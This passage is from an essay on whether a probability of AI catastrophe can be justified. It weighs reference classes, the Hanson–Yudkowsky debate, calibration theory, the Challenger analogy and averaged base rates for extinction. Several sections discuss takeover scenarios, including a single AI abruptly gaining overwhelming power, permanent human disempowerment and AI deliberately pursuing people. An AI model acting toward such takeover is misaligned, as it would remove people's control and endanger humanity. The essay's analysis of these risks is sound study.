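|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | Human population | about 250,000 years | – |
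| Farming | Farming population and world output | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | World output | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If another such jump occurs, Hanson expects the world economy to double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Yudkowsky gives Hanson's figure as one to two weeks. Both ranges are faster than the table implies, since dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks and dividing it by 60 gives about three months. A doubling time of one to two weeks would require a speed-up of roughly 400 to 800 times, larger than either earlier jump.

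The predicted date of the next jump depends on which eras go into the class. By Hanson's count, the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial one, so the next jump may be overdue. He also tentatively includes an earlier era of animal brain growth, which lasted 16 doublings. If that era is the better comparison, the jump should come by around 2075.

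Hanson wrote that people would be fools to expect all the patterns to continue, but that ignoring them also seemed foolish. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke down, Hanson put the chance of a breakdown between a quarter and a half.

None of this gives a probability of AI catastrophe, since an economy could double every month with or without humans in charge. For that question, Hanson compared relations between humans and robots to relations between groups of people. Short people do not plot to murder tall people, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars mostly happen between separate nations and ethnic groups, so he thought robots that were well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone. This reference class is closer to the question of catastrophe, but it includes only human groups.

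Yudkowsky then offered his own class, huge changes in how good designs come about, to show how easy it is to find a class that supports a given conclusion. Besides AI, it contains the origin of life, which started natural selection, and the point at which humans began to design things that evolution had not. On this class, he wrote, anyone who expects things to carry on roughly as before will "end up looking pathetically overconservative". He meant only that his class was no worse than the other two classes, although it supports the opposite conclusion to taw's, and did not claim that two events make a sound base rate.

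### Reference-class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange *reference-class tennis*. Each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion. He complains that the dispute cannot be settled before the event, and that afterwards every result looks obvious. If one AI rapidly improves itself and takes over, people will say that it resembled the origin of life and not the invention of agriculture. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say the reverse. If nothing happens, they will compare the predictions to the biblical prophecies of Daniel.

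*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 post to a mailing list, makes a similar complaint about the class of predictions made by people who said that nothing similar had ever happened. Whoever proposes that class already has a good idea of what it will contain. No list of its members exists, so the proposer has to decide case by case what belongs, and is likely to remember the cases that suit the thesis. Fox did not have that freedom, because he was recalling teams that had attempted the same job, and he disliked the forecast their results implied.

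The use of the outside view to end an argument annoyed Yudkowsky most. In a 2008 post that he quotes, Hanson warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception, and suggested that people argue from details partly to show off what they know. Yudkowsky replied that the evidence for ignoring details came from studies of homework, in which many students do much the same thing for much the same reasons. He argued that these studies give no reason to stop thinking about how a self-improving AI works. Hanson protested that he had kept debating the subject long after that post, and Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to stop discussion.

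Yudkowsky mostly prefers not to argue from comparisons. He explained his alternative in a 2008 debate with Hanson on the blog they then shared. He argued that a detailed inside view works when people can predict precisely how each part of a system will behave, as engineers could when they calculated the path of the first moon rocket before its launch. The outside view works better for projects such as textbooks, where the causes are much the same each time and the planners are too optimistic. Yudkowsky thinks both methods fail when the causes change. In such cases he recommends a "weak inside view", which means working out what would cause what and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side.

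His example is Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power every 18 months to two years. Human engineers produced that trend with brains that ran at the same speed throughout. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, Yudkowsky would expect progress to speed up, regardless of the past trend. He would not predict by how much, or whether progress would still follow a smooth curve.

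A reader who commented on *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky's post on the method, was not persuaded even by this example. The reader argued that engineers already use computers to design the next generation of chips, and need more help from them each time to keep the same pace because the problems get harder. The reader added that people had done well by trusting the graph and badly by betting against it. Yudkowsky couldn't think of a past case in which a trend and a weak inside view had clashed across a change of causes, so he had no track record for his method to offer in reply. The reader had found a cause that Yudkowsky's example left out, even though it seems reasonable to expect much faster engineers to make faster progress. The outside view guards against exactly this kind of mistake.

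The weak inside view's loose causal reasoning may support the claim that the danger is serious, but it doesn't provide a probability of catastrophe. When another reader objected that forecasts without dates can't be refuted, Yudkowsky replied that he could not conjure numbers out of thin air. Hubinger's estimate of "greater than 10% within the next decade" has both a number and a date, so the 10% must come from something other than loose causal reasoning.

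### Hanson's reply about abstractions

Hanson rejected the idea that he relied on surface resemblance while Yudkowsky relied on causes. In the 2008 debate, he argued that everyone reasons with *abstractions*, which keep some details of a thing and ignore the rest. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which is useful to know when choosing a wall ornament but useless for estimating the weight of a toolkit. Hanson judges an abstraction by whether it suits the purpose, and he thinks the best evidence that it does is a history of successful use.

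Hanson thought his own position was stronger by that standard. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the ideas economists use to explain growth. Few other analysts had adopted Yudkowsky's central idea of "optimization", meaning the power to hit a small target in a large space of possible designs. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions too, and Hanson wanted to know how well earlier forecasts that relied on them had turned out.

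Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008). He took the theory to predict that the largest jumps in growth come from changes to the process that produces designs. The arrival of human culture should then have mattered far more than farming or industry, and writing and science should have driven the later jumps. But the jumps that came with culture, farming and industry look similar in size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson concluded that a machine might be able to rewrite itself without the wisdom to do so usefully.

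This is a serious objection, since a causal theory that gets the past wrong deserves less trust about the future. But Hanson's evidence comes from economists testing their ideas on economies in which humans did the thinking, so decades of success do not show that those ideas will still work when machines do the thinking.

Yudkowsky answered that someone has to decide which events go into a class before anyone can count them. Calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" almost settles in advance that they belong in one class. Hanson had included the first three because each brought a sudden rise in growth, but choosing that feature over others already relies on a view about causes.

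Yudkowsky used the death of Socrates to illustrate the difference between forecasting from similar cases and reasoning from causes. One person predicts that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. Another has never seen a poisoning, but knows how the poison acts on nerves and muscles and predicts the same thing. The second person also relies on past cases, trusting the prediction because other organic molecules have behaved predictably many times. Causal reasoning therefore needs a track record too, although the record can cover the parts of a process instead of the whole. For superhuman AI, the parts would include how training shapes a system's aims and how well people can detect bad aims. Hanson's demand for a track record applies to claims about each of these.

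### When a reference class is only an analogy

Yudkowsky later proposed a test for when the outside view applies. If the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and can't claim the authority of the outside view.

A student's past essays easily pass this test. They vary in subject, length and time of year, and the next essay will probably differ from them by about as much as they differ from each other. AI is harder to place among past inventions. None of the plough, the steam engine and the telephone can make plans, copy itself or improve its own design. Superhuman AI could presumably do all three, so it fails the test on those features. But the same inventions varied enormously in cost, in how quickly they spread and in how many jobs they changed, and AI might fall well within the range on those features. The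 result depends on the list of features, and any formal measure of similarity would also need such a list. People who fear a catastrophe would choose the first list, because they think planning and self-improvement are what would make AI dangerous.

The test is also easier to pass when the members of the class differ widely. The origin of life and the start of human design have so little in common that self-improving AI may differ from each of them no more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky's class could therefore pass, but its two members would still be very weak evidence about a third. He has separately asked for a dozen or so examples, far more than the two in his own class.

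In 2012 Yudkowsky used the test against Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. In what he admitted was a parody, Yudkowsky described Karnofsky as expecting powerful AI to be like Google Maps, which recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would differ from Google Maps and the review site Yelp far more than those two differ from each other. One reader agreed with many of his attacks on the outside view but disliked the label "reference-class tennis". Yudkowsky had defined it so that anyone playing it was already reasoning badly, which meant the phrase could shut down an argument as effectively as "outside view" did.

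Another reply challenges the test by pointing out that ordinary forecasts also require judgement. A forecaster who uses the past ten years of Christmas shopping to predict the eleventh must judge that the same process is still at work, and must choose between the last ten years, all of adult life and every year since birth. These judgements are much easier than any about AI, but the difference is one of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor concede the same about car insurance. This seems right, and it means no sharp line separates a reference class from an analogy. But the studies of students and shoppers do not show how quickly the outside view becomes less accurate as the new case becomes less like the old ones.

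Some evidence comes from cases less like homework. In an argument on Less Wrong, one reader listed times when people expected a shortage to stop economic growth, including fears about coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s. Anyone who had ignored the details of each shortage and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted growth of about 2% to 3% a year. Yudkowsky suspected that the reader had picked examples in which things turned out as before, and mentioned nuclear weapons and the moon landing, which had no precedent. The reader answered that even these had not changed the growth trend.

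The starting date of 1800 matters a great deal. A forecaster in 1730 who relied on the farming era's doubling time of 900 years would have expected world output to grow by about 8% over the next century. In Hanson's data, the doubling time at the start of the industrial era was 58 years, a rate at which output more than triples in a century. The outside view works well except when one era gives way to another, and people who expect superhuman AI are predicting such a change.

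Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much in 2008, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. That outcome bears more directly on permanent loss of human control than any growth rate does. Averaging across their rival reference classes would not show which of them had the better reasons.

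### What people now call the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later argued that the term "outside view", which originally meant forecasting from a reference class, had become too vague to be useful. He had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He reckoned that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He had also heard one well-known model of when powerful AI might arrive called both an outside view and an inside view.

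He objects that all these methods benefit from the reputation of one. Experiments support asking students when they finished their last essay. They do not support lowering a probability because AI takeover sounds like a film plot, or doubling an estimate by feel because projects tend to overrun. Calling these methods "the outside view" makes it sound as if the experiments support them too. Kahneman corrected his team's optimism with other teams' finishing times instead of guessing the size of the correction.

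Kokotajlo quotes someone saying that because nobody has seen an AI takeoff, we must use the outside view to understand one. He thinks this is exactly backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to study. He recommends dropping the term "outside view" and naming the specific method, so that a listener can ask which reference class the speaker has in mind and why it is the best one. Yudkowsky predicted that people would just call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting" instead. Another reader thought that saying "an outside view" would be enough, because the mistake was talking as if there were only one. That reader also worried that people who gave up weak outside views would replace them with worse inside views.

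By August 2025 the vocabulary had spread to career advice. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, another Less Wrong post, argues that AI tools have made people's personal base rates obsolete. For example, the success rate of start-ups in 2010 comes from founders who had no AI to write their code. The post therefore argues that today's founders and researchers should be far more ambitious. It also claims that the chance of total failure is about the same as before, while the best possible result is now many times larger.

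The post's reasoning is sound in that a change in causes makes an old record less relevant, but the post offers no measurements to show how large the change is. A mathematician in their twenties replied that AI tools made them at most about 1.25 times as productive, and asked for examples of people who had sped up fivefold. This was one person's guess about the tools of 2025, but it was about something people could measure. The post also still uses reference classes, since it bases its advice on living through the change on people who lived through the invention of writing, the industrial revolution and the rise of computers.

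## The case that novelty weakens base rates without removing probability

The critics' first premise was that a justified probability needs either a record or a reliable theory. Supporters of the outside view mostly accept this and look for a record. Others reject the premise. They agree that every base rate is a poorer guide because superhuman AI has no close precedent, but they think a probability can still be justified.

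Their main philosophical support comes from Alan Hájek. Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in some class, and many think it refutes that theory. Hájek argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjective interpretations of probability face versions of the same problem. If he is right, abandoning frequentism doesn't avoid the problem, and anyone who thinks it rules out a probability of AI catastrophe has to explain why it doesn't rule out nearly every other probability.

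### The same problem without frequencies

On the *classical* interpretation, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. This works for a fair die, but it is harder to apply to an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with edges up to one foot long. If all edge lengths are equally possible, the chance that the next cube has an edge shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But the faces of such a cube are smaller than a quarter of a square foot, so if all face areas are equally possible, the chance is 1/4. If all volumes are equally possible, it is 1/8. Someone has to choose how to divide up the possibilities, much as someone has to choose a group for John Smith.

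On the *logical* interpretation, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate this support in simple artificial languages. Suppose the only evidence is that one ball drawn from an urn was red. In one of his systems, if the language has terms only for red and not red, the probability that the next ball is red is 2/3. If it also has terms for shiny and dull, the probability falls to 3/5, although nobody has checked whether any ball is shiny.

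*Propensity* theorists treat a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. A coin tossed by hand has a tendency of about 1/2 to land heads, while a machine that flips it in exactly the same way each time may have a tendency close to 1 to produce heads. A toss by that machine can be described as "a toss of this coin" or as "a toss by this machine at this setting", and its propensity depends on which description defines the set-up.

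On the *subjective* interpretation, a probability is a credence, or degree of belief. Stricter subjectivists want credences to match something outside the person's head, such as observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. Ten of the 100 days were in November, and it rained on eight of those. The forecasts match the frequency of rain over all 100 days but not over the November days, so whether 30% is a good credence for a November day again depends on the choice of reference class.

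Some versions of these theories avoid the problem. De Finetti's does because it requires only that credences obey the rules of probability. Some propensity theorists assign the tendency to the entire state of the world at a given moment, which leaves no choice about how to describe the set-up. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories" because they leave it obscure why anyone should use their probabilities as a guide. De Finetti's theory permits a credence of 0.9 that aliens will land next week, and nobody can measure the whole world's tendency to keep John Smith alive until sixty-one. By contrast, an insurer has a reason to use frequencies. If 12% of drivers under 25 make a claim, an insurer who charges each of them for a 12% chance of a claim will roughly break even.

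A forecaster who says that 10% is simply a personal credence, and so needs no reference class, is being consistent but gives a listener no reason to act on the 10%.

### What the probability is, and which one to act on

Hájek divides the reference class problem in two. The *metaphysical* problem is what the probability of an event could be, if that probability changes whenever someone describes the event differently. The *epistemological* problem is which of these probabilities a person should believe and act on.

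Hájek dissolves the metaphysical problem by treating conditional probability as basic. Textbooks define the probability of A given B as the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B, so they start from unconditional probabilities. But a fair coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads given that somebody tosses it, and this seems true even if there is no fact about how likely anyone is to toss it. On Hájek's view, every probability is the probability of one thing given another. Venn's thirty-year-old then has a 0.98 chance of surviving the year given his age and a 0.2 chance given his cancer, but no single chance of surviving that is independent of such conditions.

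The same treatment works for the two invented lists that gave rates of zero for new technologies and 30% for species that met a more capable rival. Both rates can be correct, each relative to its own description. But a superhuman AI may fit both descriptions, and someone deciding whether to build one has to act on a single number. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem of choosing that number remains.

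His argument therefore defeats the simple inference from "no reference class" to "no probability". AI forecasters lack a class that the facts single out as the right one, but so do forecasters of car accidents. The argument gives no reason, however, to favour 10% over 0.01% or 50%. It also does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since their essay for AI as Normal Technology had already conceded the point about car insurance and objected that the choice of class matters far more with AI.

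### What a number adds to a warning

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander argues that stating a number is practical even so, because people who refuse to give one still express the same opinion, only less clearly. For example, experts might study the available rockets and call a crewed landing on Mars before 2050 "very unlikely". They would say the same of a landing on Pluto by then, or of a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. A space agency that would plan differently at 5% and at 25% has to guess which the experts mean.

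A common objection to giving a probability is that the number suggests more knowledge than the forecaster has. Alexander replies that a probability describes how likely each outcome is, not how much information the estimate is based on. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes somebody has labelled "heads" and "tails" at random. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the 50% can ask the forecaster separately.

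The difference in knowledge also affects how much each probability changes with evidence. After five heads in a row, the chance that the fair coin lands heads next is still 1/2. For the suspect coin, if every degree of bias was equally likely at the start, the chance is now 6/7. Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars or politics. In terms of the coins, a probability is lightly held if a little evidence would change it a lot.

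Alexander is less convincing when he says that a person with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should start at 50%. The unknown process gets 50% because somebody assigned the labels at random, and nobody assigned "destroys the world" that way. Someone who began with three outcomes, such as extinction, survival without control and survival in control, could use the same reasoning to give extinction 1/3, which is the same problem as in the cube factory. But his main point is that nobody is that ignorant. People know that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

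Stating probabilities as numbers can also reveal mistakes that words would hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to today's estimate, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had only called extinction "negligible" and an attack "worrying".

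Other people can also score a numerical forecast. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. The three forecasts score 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the crowd was improving. Nobody can score President Biden's statement in late January that an invasion was "a distinct possibility", because it gave no number.

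Judging a forecaster takes many questions. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, that figure is better supported than 38%, because events they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader who used their figures would do better over the years than one who picked figures at random. Alexander tells anyone who still denies that 17% is a probability to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

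This is a good answer to von Mises, who denied that single events have probabilities. It gives less support to estimates about AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions carries over to AI. That includes Alexander's own estimate of a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100.

### Deciding before anyone can run the trials

People often have to act before anyone can collect good data. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price compares AI with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, warned that the cold could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven.

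NASA's management told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Past flights could not show who was right. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth, and a run of 24 safe flights has a probability of about 79% if the risk is 1 in 100, and of almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. The warning about that particular morning came from what the engineers knew about the seals. (The shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, which is close to the engineers' figure.)

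Price uses the shuttle case to answer people who say that engineers have objective probabilities and AI forecasters don't. Nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, so he thinks the difference is one of degree. Risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' judgement, and Price argues that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

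A rough number can be enough for a decision. Suppose losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as delaying its launch, and waiting for warmer weather removes the danger. Delay is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, so an engineer who isn't sure whether the risk is 0.5% or 5% should wait either way. A rough number isn't enough if the plausible range includes values on both sides of the threshold, as the full range of published estimates for AI probably does for many policies.

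Price's title refers to the principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. He concludes that people who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are concerned about wrongly limiting people's freedom, put the burden on people who want restrictions. No reference class would settle whether that harm matters more than the harm of wrongly dismissing a danger, which is Price's concern.

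Critics of this principle say it would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the objection isn't relevant here, since the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But the critics deny that those probabilities are worth anything, so the reply will persuade only people who already give them some weight. Price also admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about and were warning about a launch the next day.

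In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes facing a similar choice without knowing the odds. The Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

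That calculation uses only the size of the reduction in risk (0.1 percentage points, applied to about eight billion lives), so the result is the same whether the risk starts at 1% or 50%. But there is also no record from which to estimate how much mathematicians could reduce the risk, so the calculation shows only what a reduction would be worth if they achieved it.

Gowers tries to form a view by working through arguments rather than comparing reference classes. He sorts the arguments into layers: the objections that first come to mind, the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now puts that argument in the bottom layer, among objections with well-known answers. He also admits that he had avoided the subject, partly because he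 feared what he would owe his grandson if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but he thinks people should take the problem seriously. A critic could accept all of this and still object that sorting arguments into layers doesn't produce a probability.

### Probabilities as the output of a method

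Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a *prediction method*. The forecaster first makes an *abstraction*, which keeps some facts about the situation and drops the rest, then applies a *predictor*, a rule that turns the abstraction into a number. A weather service, for example, measures temperature and air pressure and feeds them into a computer model. Angelina Jolie's doctors classified her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and told her, presumably from statistics on such women, that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer.

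Even casino odds depend on a model. A gambler who gives each number on a roulette wheel the same chance is ignoring the speed of the ball. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used such details and predicted the results better. So Höltgen holds that no probability is simply a property of the event. If that is right, a critic can't dismiss a probability estimate for AI catastrophe merely because it depends on a model.

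Some of these numbers are useful because they are *calibrated*. Predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that happen. Höltgen explains the benefit with umbrellas. Carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without one causes 3, so an umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 25%. Suppose the forecast is 10% on ten days and 60% on ten others, and it rains on one of the first ten and six of the others. The table shows the annoyance that results from three policies.

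| Policy | Cost on the 10% days | Cost on the 60% days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only when the forecast is above 25% | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Umbrella every day | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| No umbrella | 3 | 18 | 21 |

A person who trusted the forecasts could have worked out all three totals in advance, without knowing which days would be wet. Höltgen proves more generally that if predictions are calibrated on each set of events that matter equally to someone, that person's total expected benefit equals the total they will actually receive. Hájek found that the no-theory theories lacked a reason for acting on probabilities, and this result supplies one.

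A method's past calibration also gives some evidence about its future accuracy. If its predictions are off by 20 percentage points on average across a large population of cases, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 cases would make it look accurate to within 5 points. For samples of 500, the share is at most 0.4%. But past calibration is evidence about a new case only if the past cases are a fair sample of a population that includes the new one, and people who think superhuman AI is unprecedented deny that they are.

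Höltgen disagrees with Hájek's view that what a forecaster has is a conditional probability. "An Englishman of fifty with consumption" is an abstraction, and two mortality tables can give different figures for it. Höltgen goes further and says that the reference class problem is not a problem, because people can choose whichever method promises calibration on the events they care about. That seems right for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but AI catastrophe is a single event, and calibration is measured over many.

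A single prediction can't be exactly calibrated unless it is 0 or 1. Hubinger's 10% for AI catastrophe will turn out to be too high by 0.1 or too low by 0.9. A forecaster might hope to solve this by pooling it with 99 unrelated 10% predictions, about ten of which should come true. Höltgen shows that predictions from several calibrated methods stay calibrated when combined.

This doesn't work when the stakes are unequal. If each of the 100 events would cost £1,000, knowing that ten will happen is enough to know that the total cost will be £10,000. If one of them would instead cost £1 billion, the total could be either £10,000 or just over £1 billion, depending on whether that event is among the ten. Höltgen's theorem requires calibration on events of equal importance, and nothing else on a forecaster's list is as important as extinction.

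Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for in a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment. A good record still gives some reason to take a high prediction more seriously than a low one, and Höltgen suggests being more cautious than the average outcome alone would justify. Höltgen uses the term *Knightian uncertainty* for cases where nobody has a method they trust, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. A critic can therefore restate premise 1 as the claim that nobody has a trustworthy method for AI catastrophe. This claim concerns only the methods people have so far, so a better method could prove it wrong.

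### Many patients and one catastrophe

Computer science research on large-scale prediction shows more exactly what a single case lacks. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted. Both models' estimates match the actual readmission rates overall, for men, for women and for each age group. But the models disagree about 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients, giving them an average chance of 40% under model A and 20% under model B. The reference class problem seems to arise for each of those 1,000 patients.

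The hospital can solve it by treating the 1,000 patients as a new reference class and counting how many return. Whatever the count, at least one model must be wrong by 10 points or more. If 250 return, A was 15 points too high and B was 5 points too low. The hospital can make both models more accurate by lowering A's predictions for this group by 15 points and raising B's by 5. It then looks for the next group on which they disagree. Each correction reduces a model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must stop. By then the models agree about nearly everyone.

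The method takes a reasonable amount of data. If the models start with an average squared error of at most 0.1, bringing them within 5 points of each other on 95% of patients takes roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 records. The number of records doesn't rise with the number of facts the models use about each patient. The result shows only that two models which both fit the evidence can't go on disagreeing about a large share of the patients once the hospital has made these checks. It doesn't reveal the true chance for any one patient, or even show that there is one.

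Forecasters who disagree about AI catastrophe may have only one case on which to compare their estimates. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2036 at 0.1% and another puts it at 30%, and 2036 arrives without one. The first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the second gave it 70%, so it favours the lower estimate by only about 1.4 to 1.

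## Whether averaging several reference classes removes the arbitrariness

A forecaster who can't defend one reference class against its rivals might use all of them. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advised forecasters to weight several classes by how relevant they seem, combine the results, and then adjust for anything the classes leave out. In his example, a visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco can consult online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. If the visitor has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, they should adjust the forecast, because none of those sources accounts for the fruit. Muehlhauser also wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

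If averaging reference classes worked for AI, the critics' third premise would matter little, since nobody would need to pick out one right class. Their fourth premise, that the classes give very different rates, would also matter less. But averaging would work only if all reasonable ways of combining the classes gave similar figures.

### Freitas-Groff's collection of classes

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried this for superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), in what he believed was the first attempt of its kind. He collected dozens of rates and sorted them into classes. The table gives his figures for human extinction within 50 years. The two right-hand columns average the rates in each class in different ways.

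| Class | What he counted | Lowest and highest rate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that died out after one arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known threats to humanity | Estimated risks from asteroids, supernovae, bioweapons and others | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions so far, of which there are none | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
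| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2 in 10 billion to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI systems so far | Recorded incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |

The last row contains a mistake, because an average cannot be higher than its highest input. Freitas-Groff calls the work "a rough, non-academic exercise" and warns readers not to treat the results as final.

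He started by weighting all the classes equally, then reduced the weight of near-duplicates and of classes he found less convincing. He gave the most weight to newly capable species, the second most to known threats, and far less to the rest. He favours the species class because most arguments about dangerous AI are about intelligence in general. If those arguments are right, they should also apply to intelligent animals, and we can test that against the fossil record. He includes known threats because superhuman AI is one of many things that people have argued could cause extinction, and because killing every human is hard whatever the cause. He suspects that this class gives too low a figure, since an AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue people deliberately.

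The prior for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. But the underlying figures cover the first 50 years after superhuman AI arrives, and that period would end in 2070 only if the AI had arrived in 2020.

Freitas-Groff separately estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, using some different reference classes, and got 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. In one class, humans are the newly capable species, and they use about half the world's land. Another treats governments and corporations as a kind of superhuman agent because they combine many minds, and government spending is about 44% of the American economy.

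He was surprised that these figures were so much higher than those for extinction. But they are shares of resources, not probabilities of losing control. People could remain in charge of machines that ran a fifth of the economy, or lose control to machines that ran much less. He suggests that the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is close to this report's definition of AI catastrophe, lies between his two ranges, so it could be anywhere from 0.01% to 60%.

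### Fifty per cent, 6.25% or 0.11%

Choices within a single class can matter as much as the choice between classes. The species class relies heavily on *megafauna*, large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths. About 50% of megafauna species died out shortly after humans arrived in their part of the world. If superhuman AI is to humans as humans were to megafauna, the base rate is 50%.

But humans are only one of many clever species. There are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average for a great ape species is therefore 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. There are about 450 species of primate, many of which also use tools or have large frontal lobes, and dividing by 450 gives 0.11%. All three figures use the same fossil evidence, but they differ because "a newly intelligent species" can mean humans, apes or primates.

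Someone who expects AI to be far more capable than people will say that only humans belong in the reference class, since gorillas never had the abilities that made humans dangerous. A sceptic can answer that this treats the one case with the worst outcome as typical. The first position seems more reasonable for superhuman AI, but the reason is a belief about what drove the mammoths to extinction, not the number of ape species.

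Other choices change the figure too. Counting genera (groups of closely related species) instead of species raises the human rate from 50% to 67%. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. People who expect AI to improve abruptly rather than slowly would use the higher rates.

The estimate also depends on how fast an AI would do damage. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so measuring time in calendar years gives almost no extinctions in the first 50. Freitas-Groff also considered measuring time by computation, on the assumption that an AI does as much damage as a species that has done the same amount of thinking. On that measure, 50 years of superhuman AI is long enough to cover the whole human record. He gave each measure half the weight. Equal weights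 are a fair way to express uncertainty, but no past case supports either measure, and a reader who was sure that calendar time was right would set the human part of the record to zero.

### A rate for something that has never happened

No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero, but few people would conclude that the next invention carries no risk. In such cases, statisticians start with a prior for the unknown rate and update it on the historical record.

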